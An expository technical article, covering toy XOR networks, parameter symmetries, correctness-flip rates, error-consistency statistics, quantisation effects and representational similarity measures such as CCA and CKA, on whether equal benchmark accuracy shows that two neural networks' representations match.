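# Does equal benchmark accuracy show that two models' representations match?

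## What it can mean for two representations to match

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs fit a collection of examples. Many settings of the weights fit the same examples, so two networks can do equally well on a test while computing different intermediate values. This matters when replacing one network with another, because the usual evidence for such a swap is benchmark accuracy, the share of items in a fixed test set (the benchmark) that a model answers correctly.

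### A small network

Take a task with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 0 or 1. The correct answer is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal, a rule that logicians call exclusive or (XOR). Network A solves it with one intermediate, or hidden, layer of two units:

- unit 1 = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- unit 2 = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- output = unit 1 + unit 2

Each unit forms a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a fixed function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The output is the probability that the network assigns to the answer 1.

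A unit's activation is the number it produces for a given input. A layer's representation of an input is the vector of all its units' activations for that input. For n inputs, the layer's activation matrix has n rows, each the representation of one input, and one column per unit. The head is the part of the network after the layer, which turns the representation into an output. In network A, the head is a single addition. Large models have dozens of layers with thousands of units each, and an analyst can split the network after any layer.

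Network B solves the same task with other units. Its first is ReLU(x₁ + x₂), its second is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and its head subtracts twice the second from the first. The activation matrices of the two networks, side by side, are:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | A, unit 1 | A, unit 2 | B, unit 1 | B, unit 2 | Output of A and of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
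| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Both networks score 100% on a benchmark made of these four items, but they compute different functions. At x₁ = x₂ = ½, network A outputs 0 and network B outputs 1. A and B are hand-made, but ordinary training also produces different functions that solve the same task. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) trained two-unit ReLU networks on XOR from random starting weights. They obtained six distinct solutions in two families, and the two families compute different functions.

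### Four occasions for a comparison

A comparison usually involves a reference model, which someone has already tested or trusts, and a candidate model proposed as its equivalent. Candidates differ in how much they inherit from the reference.

Engineers compress a model to save memory and computing time, either by storing its weights at lower precision (quantisation) or by deleting some of them (pruning). The compressed copy inherits almost everything from the original, and its surviving units keep their places, so it makes sense to compare the two models unit by unit. Kutomanov (2026), in *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, says a similarity measure can be used to check such copies and to detect whether one model is a disguised derivative of another.

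A fine-tuned or updated version also starts from the reference model's weights, but further training on new data changes them. Here the developer wants some behaviour to change and needs to know what else changed with it.

A distilled student is a separate, usually smaller network that learns to reproduce the reference model's outputs. Standard training minimizes the KL divergence, the average log ratio between the two models' output probabilities. This basic form of distillation does not directly constrain the student's hidden layers, which may have a different number of units from the reference model's.

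An independently trained network shares only the task, and perhaps the data, with the reference model. Its training started from different random weights, so its seventh unit has no particular relation to the reference model's seventh unit.

The stakes also vary. A phone maker may only want the same photo labels at lower cost. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a category of "similarly safe" models, and matching labels would be weak evidence that a model belongs in it.

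### Six claims that two models match

"Match" is ambiguous in all these cases, as is "replace". In *The Illusion of Replacement*, Rezaee (2026) reviewed attempts to use language models in place of specialised architectures and distinguished eight senses of replacement. For example, a model may reproduce another's outputs without performing the same computation, or match its accuracy without being as robust. In one experiment covered by the review, Tan and colleagues removed the language model from three widely cited time-series systems, and the much smaller systems that remained matched or outperformed the originals, so the accuracy of the full systems was not evidence that the language model was doing the forecasting.

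We distinguish six claims about two networks and their representations. For each claim, we give a pair of models that satisfies it but not the next one.

1. Equal score. Two networks each get three of the four XOR items right, but one errs on (0, 0) and the other on (1, 1).
2. Same answers, item by item. A copy of network A outputs 0.4 in place of 0 and 0.6 in place of 1, which leaves all four answers as they were and changes every probability.
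3. Same output probabilities. Set the head weights of network A to zero and compare it with a network whose hidden units are zero on every input. Both always output 0, but a new head could recover XOR from the first hidden layer and could not from the second.
4. Same information usable for one task. The hidden layers of A and B both suffice for XOR. But A gives (0, 0) and (1, 1) the same representation, while B keeps those two apart and merges (0, 1) with (1, 0).
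5. Same information about the input. Put the four units of A and B together in one layer and build two networks on it, one whose head uses only A's pair and one whose head uses only B's pair. The representations are identical, and the heads depend on different parts of them.
6. Same features used in the same way. A feature is a property of the input that the activations encode, such as "x₁ exceeds x₂". This claim fails for the pair of networks just described, and the failure has consequences: at (½, ½) one outputs 0 and the other 1.

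The list runs from weaker claims to stronger ones, but a stronger claim does not always imply the weaker ones. Identical probabilities entail identical answers, which entail an equal score. The fourth and fifth claims, however, are about what a layer contains. They do not determine the outputs, because one of two identical layers may have a good head and the other a bad one. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) defines both claims precisely. Two representations hold the same information about a task if, given either one, the other adds nothing about the correct answer. Replacing the correct answer with the input in this definition gives the fifth claim. The fifth claim therefore entails the fourth for every task whose answers the input determines, much as a match on a fine-grained task carries over to coarser versions of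 it. The fourth does not entail the fifth, because two networks can discard different irrelevant details, as A and B do.

Whether two layers hold the same usable information depends on the kind of head allowed, because a head that can only form weighted sums may miss information that a more complex head would extract.

All six claims also depend on the set of inputs. A and B have the same outputs on the benchmark but different outputs at (½, ½). Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, warn that high agreement on a test set may only mean that its items were easy, and that inputs unlike the training data tend to amplify the differences between models.

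### Why identical numbers are the wrong test

Subtracting one network's weights or activations from the other's doesn't settle whether their representations match, because both can differ between networks that compute the same function. Swapping the two hidden units of network A, along with their connections to the head, swaps two columns of the activation matrix but leaves the output unchanged for every possible input. Multiplying the weights into unit 1 by 10 and its weight in the head by 1/10 also preserves the output. Because ReLU(10z) = 10 × ReLU(z), the first column grows tenfold and the smaller head weight cancels the change exactly.

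Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, survey such transformations, which specialists call parameter symmetries. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) shows that a ReLU layer of d units has d! orderings and one free positive scaling factor for each unit. Ten units already allow 3,628,800 orderings. Reordering works with any function, provided all the units apply the same one. Rescaling needs a function like ReLU and fails for other common choices such as the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent, though with the hyperbolic tangent the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights can be flipped together.

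Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have a symmetry of their own. Their attention mechanism scores how relevant one position in a text is to another, and the scores depend on two weight matrices only through their product. As Zhao and colleagues explain, multiplying one matrix by any invertible matrix and the other by its inverse therefore leaves the scores unchanged.

*Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) states that a quantity that changes under a function-preserving transformation is a property of the particular weights, not of the function they implement. No benchmark can distinguish weight settings that implement the same function. In *PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space*, Honavar, Keshri and colleagues (2026) group together all the settings that give the same predictions and prove that the loss is constant within each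 group, both on a sample and in the whole population.

For a compressed copy, a very small difference in the weights is still evidence of a match, since the copy keeps the original's order and scale. A large difference proves little in any of the four cases. A sensible measure must be designed to ignore some kinds of change, which are called its invariances. The right invariances depend on the case. Rotating a representation is often harmless, but Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word representations in which a single axis runs from "dark" to "bright", where rotation destroys the axis's meaning.

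### Representational and functional similarity

Researchers have developed two families of measures for these problems. Representational similarity is how alike two activation matrices are, regardless of how a head uses them. Functional similarity is how alike two models or representations are in what they can be used to do, and researchers measure it through outputs. The first four claims in the list are functional and the fifth is representational. The sixth needs evidence of both kinds.

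Klabunde and colleagues note that if two networks' outputs differ substantially, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference. Similar outputs, however, don't show whether the representations match.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed networks with two layers of weights and no ReLU, where the output is W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged but can stretch or rotate the hidden representation. They also took a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units, trained to recognise handwritten digits, and adjusted it until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images, displayed as a picture, resembled two elephants. This procedure preserved only the predicted label of every training image. Using transformations that preserve the function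 exactly, they could still make the pattern of similarities between inputs' hidden representations unrelated to the task.

A wide network has more of this freedom than a narrow one. Theiss and colleagues proved that, for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the range of similarity scores compatible with a fixed function grows with the number of units up to a limit that is the same for every function. Much of this is due to spare units, whose outgoing weights are zero. A spare unit doesn't affect the output, but it adds a column to the activation matrix, and that column can have any scale. Someone could copy another network's features into spare units, amplify them, and obtain a high similarity score between two networks that compute unrelated functions.

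Two results suggest that training uses only part of the freedom networks have to compute the same function with different representations. Braun and colleagues found that in their linear networks, robustness to noise in the weights forces the similarities between inputs into a pattern fixed by the training data, but robustness to noise in the inputs does not. Theiss and colleagues showed that choosing the smallest weights that implement a given function can single out one pattern of similarities, under conditions that all six of their XOR solutions meet. Common training methods favour small weights, so trained networks may resemble each other more than the theory requires.

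In trained networks, functional and representational similarity still don't always occur together. Almudévar and Ortega made 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 image classifiers. When each representation could reconstruct the other almost perfectly, a head built for one nearly always worked on a suitably converted version of the other. But many pairs with low representational similarity also passed this functional test. The experiments covered no transformers, so the proportions may not carry over to language models. The first result doesn't conflict with the pair of networks that share a layer and differ in their heads, because it concerns what a head could extract from a representation, and an existing head may depend on something else.

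Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied models that assign a vector to each possible label and give high probability to the labels whose vectors align with the final representation, as most classifiers and language models do. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and their label vectors are varied enough to span the whole space, their final representations are equal up to an invertible linear map. Nielsen and colleagues proved that nearly equal probabilities do not guarantee nearly equivalent representations.

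Their construction starts from a model in which the representations form one cluster around each label's vector. A second model assigns the same vectors to different labels, and each cluster moves with its label, so clusters that were neighbours in the first model can now lie far apart. Both models prefer the same label for every input and differ only in the small probabilities they give to the others. Lengthening the label vectors shrinks those probabilities towards zero, and the KL divergence between the models shrinks with them. The representations stay where they were, and no linear map connects one model's representations to the other's. In experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Nielsen and colleagues found trained models with similarly good performance and substantially different representations, apparently for a similar reason. In their synthetic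 experiments, wider networks had more similar representations, which again suggests that representations differ less in practice than in the worst case.

Equal accuracy establishes the first of the six claims for the items in the benchmark. Does it also support any of the other five, and what further evidence would each need?

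## Comparing answers item by item instead of comparing scores

Two equally accurate models can differ widely in which items they answer correctly. Suppose a reference model and a candidate model each answer 80 of 100 benchmark items correctly. They may get the same 80 right, or the candidate may solve all 20 items that the reference fails and fail 20 that the reference solves, in which case they differ on 40 items. An item that one model answers correctly and the other incorrectly is a correctness flip, so when both models are 80% accurate, the flip rate can be anywhere from 0% to 40%. If the models' errors were statistically independent, the rate would be 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, or 32%.

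*The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) derives general limits on the flip rate, the share of items that exactly one of the two models answers correctly. When both models have accuracy a, the share that both answer correctly can be anywhere from max(0, 2a − 1) to a. The flip rate is twice the gap between a and that share, so it can reach 2a or 2(1 − a), whichever is smaller. When the accuracies differ, the flip rate is at least the difference between them but can be higher. If accuracy falls from 80% to 77%, for example, the flip rate can be anywhere from 3% to 43%.

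### Correcting for chance

A raw flip rate is hard to interpret, because two accurate models agree on most items simply by being right most of the time. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, dealt with this when comparing the mistakes of image classifiers with those of people. They took Cohen's kappa, an older statistic for agreement between two raters, and applied it to whether each answer was correct:

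κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of items that both models get right or both get wrong. Expected agreement is the share they would have if their errors were independent, a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) for accuracies a₁ and a₂. For two models at 80%, it is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. If only one of the two models is right on 10% of items, observed agreement is 0.90 and κ = (0.90 − 0.68)/0.32 = 0.69. A κ of 1 means the models succeed and fail on exactly the same items, and 0 means they agree no more than independent models would.

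An intermediate kappa can be pictured as partial copying. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) shows that if the candidate copies the reference's outcome on a fixed share of items, chosen at random, and answers the rest independently with the same accuracy, kappa equals that share. A kappa of 0.69 therefore corresponds to copying 69% of the outcomes.

The same flip rate can mean very different things at different accuracies:

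| Accuracy of both models | Largest possible flip rate | Flip rate if errors are independent | Kappa at a 10% flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 0.80 |
| 80% | 40% | 32% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 20% | 18% | 0.44 |
| 95% | 10% | 9.5% | −0.05 |
| 99% | 2% | 2% | impossible |

If both models score 95%, a 10% flip rate means they never fail on the same item. If both score 99%, the flip rate can't exceed 2%, however different the models are.

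*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* points out two limits of kappa (κ). It is undefined when both models are perfect, since there are no errors to compare, and its range depends on the gap between the two accuracies. With accuracies of 80% and 90%, for example, κ cannot exceed 0.62, even if the better model solves everything the weaker one solves. The flip rate and both accuracies are therefore worth reporting alongside κ.

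### Whether capable models make the same mistakes

Kappa on correctness treats any two wrong answers as agreement, even if one model chose B and the other D. It also ignores probabilities. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement) to address both problems. For multiple-choice items it has the same form as kappa, with new definitions of the two terms:

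- observed agreement = the average over items of Σ p₁(o) p₂(o), where the sum runs over the answer options and p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities the two models give to option o
- expected agreement = m₁m₂ + (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)r, where m₁ and m₂ are the average probabilities the models give to the correct option, and r is the average of 1/(number of options − 1)

Observed agreement is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. This makes CAPA useful for studying shared errors but awkward for checking whether one model is a copy of another. If a model gives 0.8 to the correct option of every four-option item and divides the rest evenly, its observed agreement with an exact duplicate is 0.64 + 3 × (0.2/3)² = 0.653. Expected agreement is also 0.653, so CAPA is 0. Goel and colleagues allow a version that gives probability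 1 to each model's chosen option and 0 to the others, and under that version a duplicate scores 1.

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 language models from a public leaderboard, using two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group, so that closely related models would not inflate the result. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

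In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern by counting how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions with three wrong options each, this happened about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for uniform guessing. More accurate pairs agreed more often, even when the models came from different developers. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. Agreement that high on thousands of errors is strong evidence of a common origin, which comparing accuracies would not have revealed.

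The usual 60% is harder to interpret because models choose some wrong options more often than others. If most models that miss an item make the same mistake, two unrelated models will often share it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore sets the chance level separately for each item, based on how often other models give the same wrong answer to it. Errors in a benchmark's answer key could also contribute, because two capable models that both find the true answer would be counted as sharing a mistake.

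Newer results are consistent with this but don't establish the cause. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges of which of two responses is better. On one dataset, the errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.07 between a leading model and an open-weight one. The gap was smaller on a second dataset. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) measured agreement beyond chance of 0.056 between two models from 2024 and 0.178 between two from 2026. Its 2026 models were also mostly closed and more often top-tier, so the comparison can't separate the effect of age from that of capability.

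Even the later figures are far from the agreement expected of a replacement. Averages over pairs can also understate how often models all fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all 15 models in a pool failed on the same 16 of 480 items, many more than the average correlation between pairs predicted.

### Flips in compressed models

A compressed copy should match the reference model's answers much more closely, since it inherits nearly all of that model. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) provides the standard early evidence. It compared 16-bit language models from the Llama 2 and Yi families with copies made by six quantisation schemes. Across seven tasks, accuracy generally stayed within 2 percentage points of the original, but up to 13.6% of items flipped between correct and incorrect.

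That maximum comes from the smallest Llama 2 model, whose accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, also fell by 2.4 points. In contrast, a model from the company Cohere had the same accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, before and after 8-bit quantisation (69.5%), yet 12.4% of the items flipped, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. But one scheme, which stored the weights in 8 bits and kept activations at 16, flipped at most 1.4% of MMLU items in any of the five models.

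Dutta and colleagues also removed whole layers or individual weights, and flips rose steadily while accuracy barely changed. In *One Model, Two Precisions*, Khan and T (2026) simulated quantisation of a model with 0.6 billion weights and tested it on 8,398 questions. The 8-bit version scored 49.5% and the 6-bit version 49.8%, yet 15.8% of their answers differed. This figure includes changes from one wrong option to another, so it is not directly comparable with a correctness flip rate. Even the 8-bit version differed from the 16-bit original on 5.0% of answers.

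Gains and losses nearly balance, even though most answers are correct to begin with and each question has only one right option but several wrong ones. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the top margin, the difference in probability between a model's two most likely options. Quantisation changes all the probabilities slightly, and a slight change can reverse the order of two options only if their probabilities were close.

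Wrong answers tend to have smaller margins. For the largest Llama 2 model on MMLU, the average margin was 0.76 when the answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of that model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. The original scored 63%, and out of every 100 items the net effect was roughly:

- 3.2 right answers became wrong
- 2.4 wrong answers became right
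- 2.4 wrong answers became different wrong answers

Accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, although 8 answers had changed. About half of the wrong answers that changed became correct, more than the third expected by chance, because the correct option is often the model's second choice when it answers wrongly. The balance between correct answers gained and lost depends on the model's accuracy and margins and on how much the compression disturbs them. Severe compression usually loses more correct answers than it gains.

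Whether the flips matter depends on the use. Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy may suffice if the real task closely resembles the benchmark. To test open-ended conversation, they had GPT-4 grade answers to 80 two-part questions. The largest Llama 2 model's score fell from 7.4 out of 10 to about 7.0 after 4-bit quantisation, but the 4-bit copy of the middle-sized model scored higher than its original, which they attributed to noise in the grading. They describe flips as a warning that behaviour has changed, which may or may not lead to visible harm. The flip count also weights every item equally, so a flip on a trivia question counts as much as one on a medical question or on a request the model should refuse.

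### Why perplexity can stay the same

Developers often check a compressed language model's perplexity as well as its accuracy. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability the model assigns to the tokens that actually follow. Lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better.

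Perplexity, like accuracy, is an average, so increases in probability on some tokens can offset decreases on others. A model that gives two successive tokens a probability of 0.5 each has a perplexity of 2 on them. A compressed copy that gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3125 also has a perplexity of 2, because the product of the two probabilities is still 0.25.

Dutta and colleagues showed this by adding random noise to the log probabilities of a Llama 2 model. Perplexity stayed at 5.70 at every noise level, but the share of tokens in a Wikipedia text that the model ranked first fell from 61% without noise to 43% at a standard deviation of 3 and 22% at 5. They offer the experiment as an analogy for quantisation, which need not behave like added noise. However, the changes they measured token by token after real quantisation were roughly symmetric around zero.

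KL divergence avoids this problem because it compares the two models' whole distributions at each position. It is zero where the distributions are identical and positive where they differ, so changes at one position can't cancel changes at another. In the noise experiment, it rose from 0 to 5.67.

### Total variation and KL divergence

Total variation is another distance in which differences cannot cancel out. At each position, it is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' next-token probabilities. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If the two models sample their next tokens in a way coordinated to make them agree as often as possible, total variation is the rate at which they still differ.

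Many systems always choose the top-ranked token instead of sampling at random. For these systems, what matters is whether there is a token flip, meaning a position where the two models rank different tokens first. A small total variation can flip the token at a position, while a much larger one can leave it unchanged. If one model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and the other gives them 0.49 and 0.51, the total variation is only 0.02, but the token flips. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01 in one model and 0.60 and 0.40 in the other, the total variation is 0.39, but both models rank the same token first.

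Averaged over many positions, the token flip rate and total variation are close. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured both on 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 open models, using five collections of text and nine kinds of alteration. At each position, the original and the copy received the same preceding text. The ratio of token flip rate to total variation had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. So if total variation averages 0.04, about 4% of the top-ranked tokens have probably changed.

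KL divergence has no such simple conversion to token flips. When a model's scores change slightly, KL divergence grows as the square of that change, while the gap between the two leading tokens shifts in proportion to it. Token flips therefore grow roughly as the square root of KL divergence. The multiplier on the square root varied about fourfold across models and texts, from 0.13 to 0.57, so a KL divergence of 0.01 could correspond to between 1.3% and 5.7% token flips.

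Most of this variation comes from the order of averaging and taking square roots. Suppose every token in a four-token text has a KL divergence of 0.01, while in a second four-token text one token has 0.04 and the rest have zero. Both average 0.01, but the average of the square roots is 0.10 for the first text and 0.05 for the second, so the second should have about half as many token flips. Mathematical solutions resemble the second text because most of their tokens are nearly certain and most of the change is in a few tokens, whereas in ordinary prose the change is spread more evenly.

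This matters most when comparing figures from different reports. Felicio took all pairs of copies whose token flip rates differed by at least 10% and checked whether each distance gave the larger value to the copy with more flips. When the two copies came from different models and different texts, KL divergence got the order wrong in 10.8% of pairs and total variation in 1.3%. When both were copies of one model tested on one text, KL divergence was wrong in 0.2% of pairs, so it works well for ranking copies within a single report.

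Token flips and total variation have been found to be nearly equal in experiments, but only a weaker relationship can be proved. A token can flip only if the total variation at that position is at least half the probability margin between the top two tokens, which would allow far more flips than Felicio observed. In a test on three further models, with predictions registered in advance, 37 of 38 copies that ran on real quantised software or were released by developers stayed within the expected range. In the wider set of copies, however, the median ratio fell to 0.91 for one model on computer code.

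Felicio argues that the ratio stays near one because compression disturbs a model's scores much as random noise would. Fine-tuning pushes the scores in chosen directions, so it may not follow the same rule. Felicio did not test fine-tuned models in general or distilled students. Comparing next-token distributions also requires the two models to share a vocabulary, and independently trained models often don't.

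### The amount of change and its direction

A token flip doesn't necessarily change whether the answer is correct. The new token may be a synonym, or it may be the wrong digit in a calculation. A 200-token solution with a 1% token flip rate contains two token flips on average, which may or may not change the final answer. The measurements also give both models the same preceding text, so they don't capture how an early difference can change the rest of a response.

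In an extreme case reported by Felicio, two methods of deleting weights from a small Gemma model produced the same KL divergence and nearly the same token flip rate on mathematics problems. But one method lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while the other raised it by 4.8.

Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, separate the amount of change from its effect. They call an item a leapfrog if the compressed copy is right where the reference is wrong, and a drop in the opposite case. The volume is the number of leapfrogs plus drops, which is the number of correctness flips. The direction f is the share of them that are leapfrogs. For a benchmark of N items, each marked right or wrong,

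copy's score = reference's score + volume × (2f − 1)/N.

If exactly half of the flips are gains (f = 1/2), the last term is zero however many flips there are, and the scores are equal. The 4-bit copy of Llama 2 had 5.6 flips per 100 items, and 43% of them were gains. With these figures, the formula gives the copy's 0.8-point fall in score.

Nikolić and colleagues then tested whether KL divergence predicts benchmark scores, using 28 quantised copies of one Qwen model and 41 of Mistral's Devstral. Across all copies of each model, higher KL divergence went with lower scores, with rank correlations of −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral. Among the copies closest to the original, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither distinguishable from zero. KL divergence in these copies still correlated with the number of flips (0.94 and 0.55), but not reliably with their direction.

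These close groups contained only 17 and 16 copies, and the finding is partly circular because the researchers drew the boundary where the correlation was no longer significant. They repeated the analysis on all copies that kept at least 99% of the original's score and got correlations of −0.07 and −0.23. That removes the circularity, though scores that barely vary will correlate weakly with anything. The researchers also work at ByteShape, whose own quantised model was among those tested. A separate experiment on programming problems gives their conclusion some support. When exactly one of two quantised copies solved a problem, it was the copy with the lower KL divergence on that problem in only 42–49% of cases.

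Low divergence is therefore evidence that a copy behaves like the original, while a benchmark score is evidence of how good its answers are. A buyer who only wants correct answers may accept many flips if f is at least one half. A buyer who has tested the original and wants those tests to remain valid needs few flips in either direction, because the tests did not cover the changed behaviour, even where it is an improvement.

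### What agreement on benchmark items leaves open

Item-by-item agreement still depends on which items the benchmark contains. In *Rashomon Alignment*, Santos, van der Putten and colleagues (2026) trained two classifiers of different kinds on an artificial problem with two input variables. Both were 94% accurate, but they agreed on only 45% of inputs sampled evenly across the whole range. The researchers also compared heavily pruned and unpruned decision trees on 92 real datasets. On several of these, the trees agreed on more than 80% of the test items but on less than 30% of evenly sampled inputs. Many evenly sampled inputs would never occur in practice, so the lower figure overstates the practical risk. It still shows that agreement on test items does little to constrain a model's answers elsewhere.

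Two models can also produce the same outputs in different ways. On the four XOR items, networks A and B have no correctness flips and a total variation of zero, but their hidden layers represent those items differently.

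## Comparing the geometry of activations: SVCCA, CKA and related measures

The similarity between the hidden layers of networks A and B on the four XOR items can be 0.5, 0.04 or −0.87, depending on the measure. The measures are invariant to different transformations of the activations, so choosing one means deciding which differences between two models don't matter.

### From two models to a score

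All these measures share one procedure:

1. Choose n inputs and run both models on them.
2. Record the activations of one layer in each model. This gives two activation matrices, X with n rows and p₁ columns and Y with n rows and p₂ columns. The rows must refer to the same inputs in the same order. The columns need not correspond, and for most measures the widths p₁ and p₂ can differ.
3. Centre both matrices by subtracting each column's mean.
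4. Compute the measure.
5. Repeat for other pairs of layers. Two models with 32 layers each give a grid of 1,024 scores.

The score depends on the choice of inputs, because centring removes anything that is constant across them. If every input is a harmless question, a unit that responds only to dangerous requests has the same value in every row, and centring turns its column into zeros. The score is then the same whether or not the candidate model has such a unit.

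The analyst must also decide what counts as a row. Many image networks apply the same units at every position in a picture. When comparing the same layer in two networks, *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) gives each position in each picture its own row. When comparing different layers, whose positions don't correspond, it gives each position its own columns, which can make the matrices very wide.

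### Canonical correlation and its variants

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is a statistical method from the 1930s. It finds a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate with each other as strongly as possible. Their correlation is ρ₁. It then finds the best pair of sums that are uncorrelated with the first pair, which gives ρ₂, and so on until the narrower layer, with p₁ columns, has no directions left. The usual score is the average:

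mean CCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_p₁) / p₁

For networks A and B, ρ₁ is 1 because unit 1 + unit 2 in A and unit 1 − 2 × unit 2 in B both equal the XOR answer. The remaining variation distinguishes (0, 1) from (1, 0) in A and (0, 0) from (1, 1) in B. These distinctions are uncorrelated, so ρ₂ is 0 and their mean, (ρ₁ + ρ₂)/2, is 0.5.

Mean CCA stays the same under any invertible linear transformation of either representation, such as rotating it or stretching some directions more than others. Raghu and colleagues wanted this invariance because the next layer starts by computing weighted sums, so it could undo any such transformation. CCA is suited to testing whether two layers hold the same information in a form that a linear head could use.

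However, the invariance makes CCA unreliable when there are few inputs. Centring four inputs leaves three dimensions, and any two planes in three dimensions share a line, so A and B were certain to have one perfect correlation, whatever their units computed. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proved a general version of this. If two layers each have as many independent columns as there are inputs, any measure with this invariance gives both the same score against any third layer. A layer of 4,096 units therefore needs far more than 4,096 inputs for mean CCA to be informative.

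SVCCA, the method of Raghu and colleagues, reduces the number of directions first. It has three steps:

1. Find the principal components of each matrix, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much variance they account for.
2. Keep the leading components of each matrix until they account for 99% of its variance, and discard the rest.
3. Apply CCA to what remains and average the correlations.

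SVCCA ignores linear transformations only if they don't change which directions pass the 99% threshold. It also ignores whatever lies in the discarded directions, which Raghu and colleagues regarded as mostly noise. When they kept only the 25 leading SVCCA directions of a 512-unit layer in a network trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy was nearly the same as with all 512 dimensions. This is good evidence that CIFAR-10 accuracy requires few directions. But the experiment treats directions as noise if removing them barely changes benchmark accuracy, so a direction needed only for inputs outside the benchmark would look like noise too.

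Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps all the directions and gives more weight to some of them. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, noticed that many of the correlations between a layer and its final state were still changing long after the network's performance had settled. They concluded that a plain average gives too much weight to noise. Their score is

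PWCCA = Σ αᵢρᵢ / Σ αᵢ, where αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|

Here hᵢ is the i-th weighted sum of X's columns, scaled to length 1, and xⱼ is X's j-th column. The weight αᵢ is large when hᵢ accounts for much of X's activity. Morcos and colleagues chose this weighting on the hypothesis that such directions matter more to the representation. The weights αᵢ come from X alone, so swapping the two models changes the score. For the XOR networks, the score is 0.41 when the weights come from A and 0.19 when they come from B. PWCCA is useful when the candidate model needs to preserve the reference model's dominant directions.

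### Centered kernel alignment

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares relations between inputs instead of matching directions. For each representation, take the dot product of every pair of rows, which is large when the two inputs have long activation vectors pointing the same way. This gives two n × n tables, XXᵀ and YYᵀ. Linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between them, treating each table as one long vector. An equivalent formula is quicker to compute when there are more inputs than units:

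CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating or reflecting a representation, reordering its units, or multiplying all its activations by the same number doesn't change the score, but stretching one direction relative to the others does.

Kornblith and colleagues also showed how CKA relates to CCA. Both can be written as a sum of squared correlations between pairs of principal components, one from each model. CCA weights every pair equally, while CKA weights each pair by the product of the two components' variances. Networks A and B share the XOR answer perfectly, but it accounts for only a third of the variance in A's layer and an eleventh in B's, so their CKA is 0.04.

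Because CKA is sensitive to stretching, it can be below 1 even when two networks compute the same function. Multiplying A's unit 1 by ten and dividing its head weight by ten preserves the network's function, but the CKA between the original and rescaled layers is only 0.75, while mean CCA is 1. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves more generally that equivalent networks can weight their internal axes differently, so their linear CKA need not be high.

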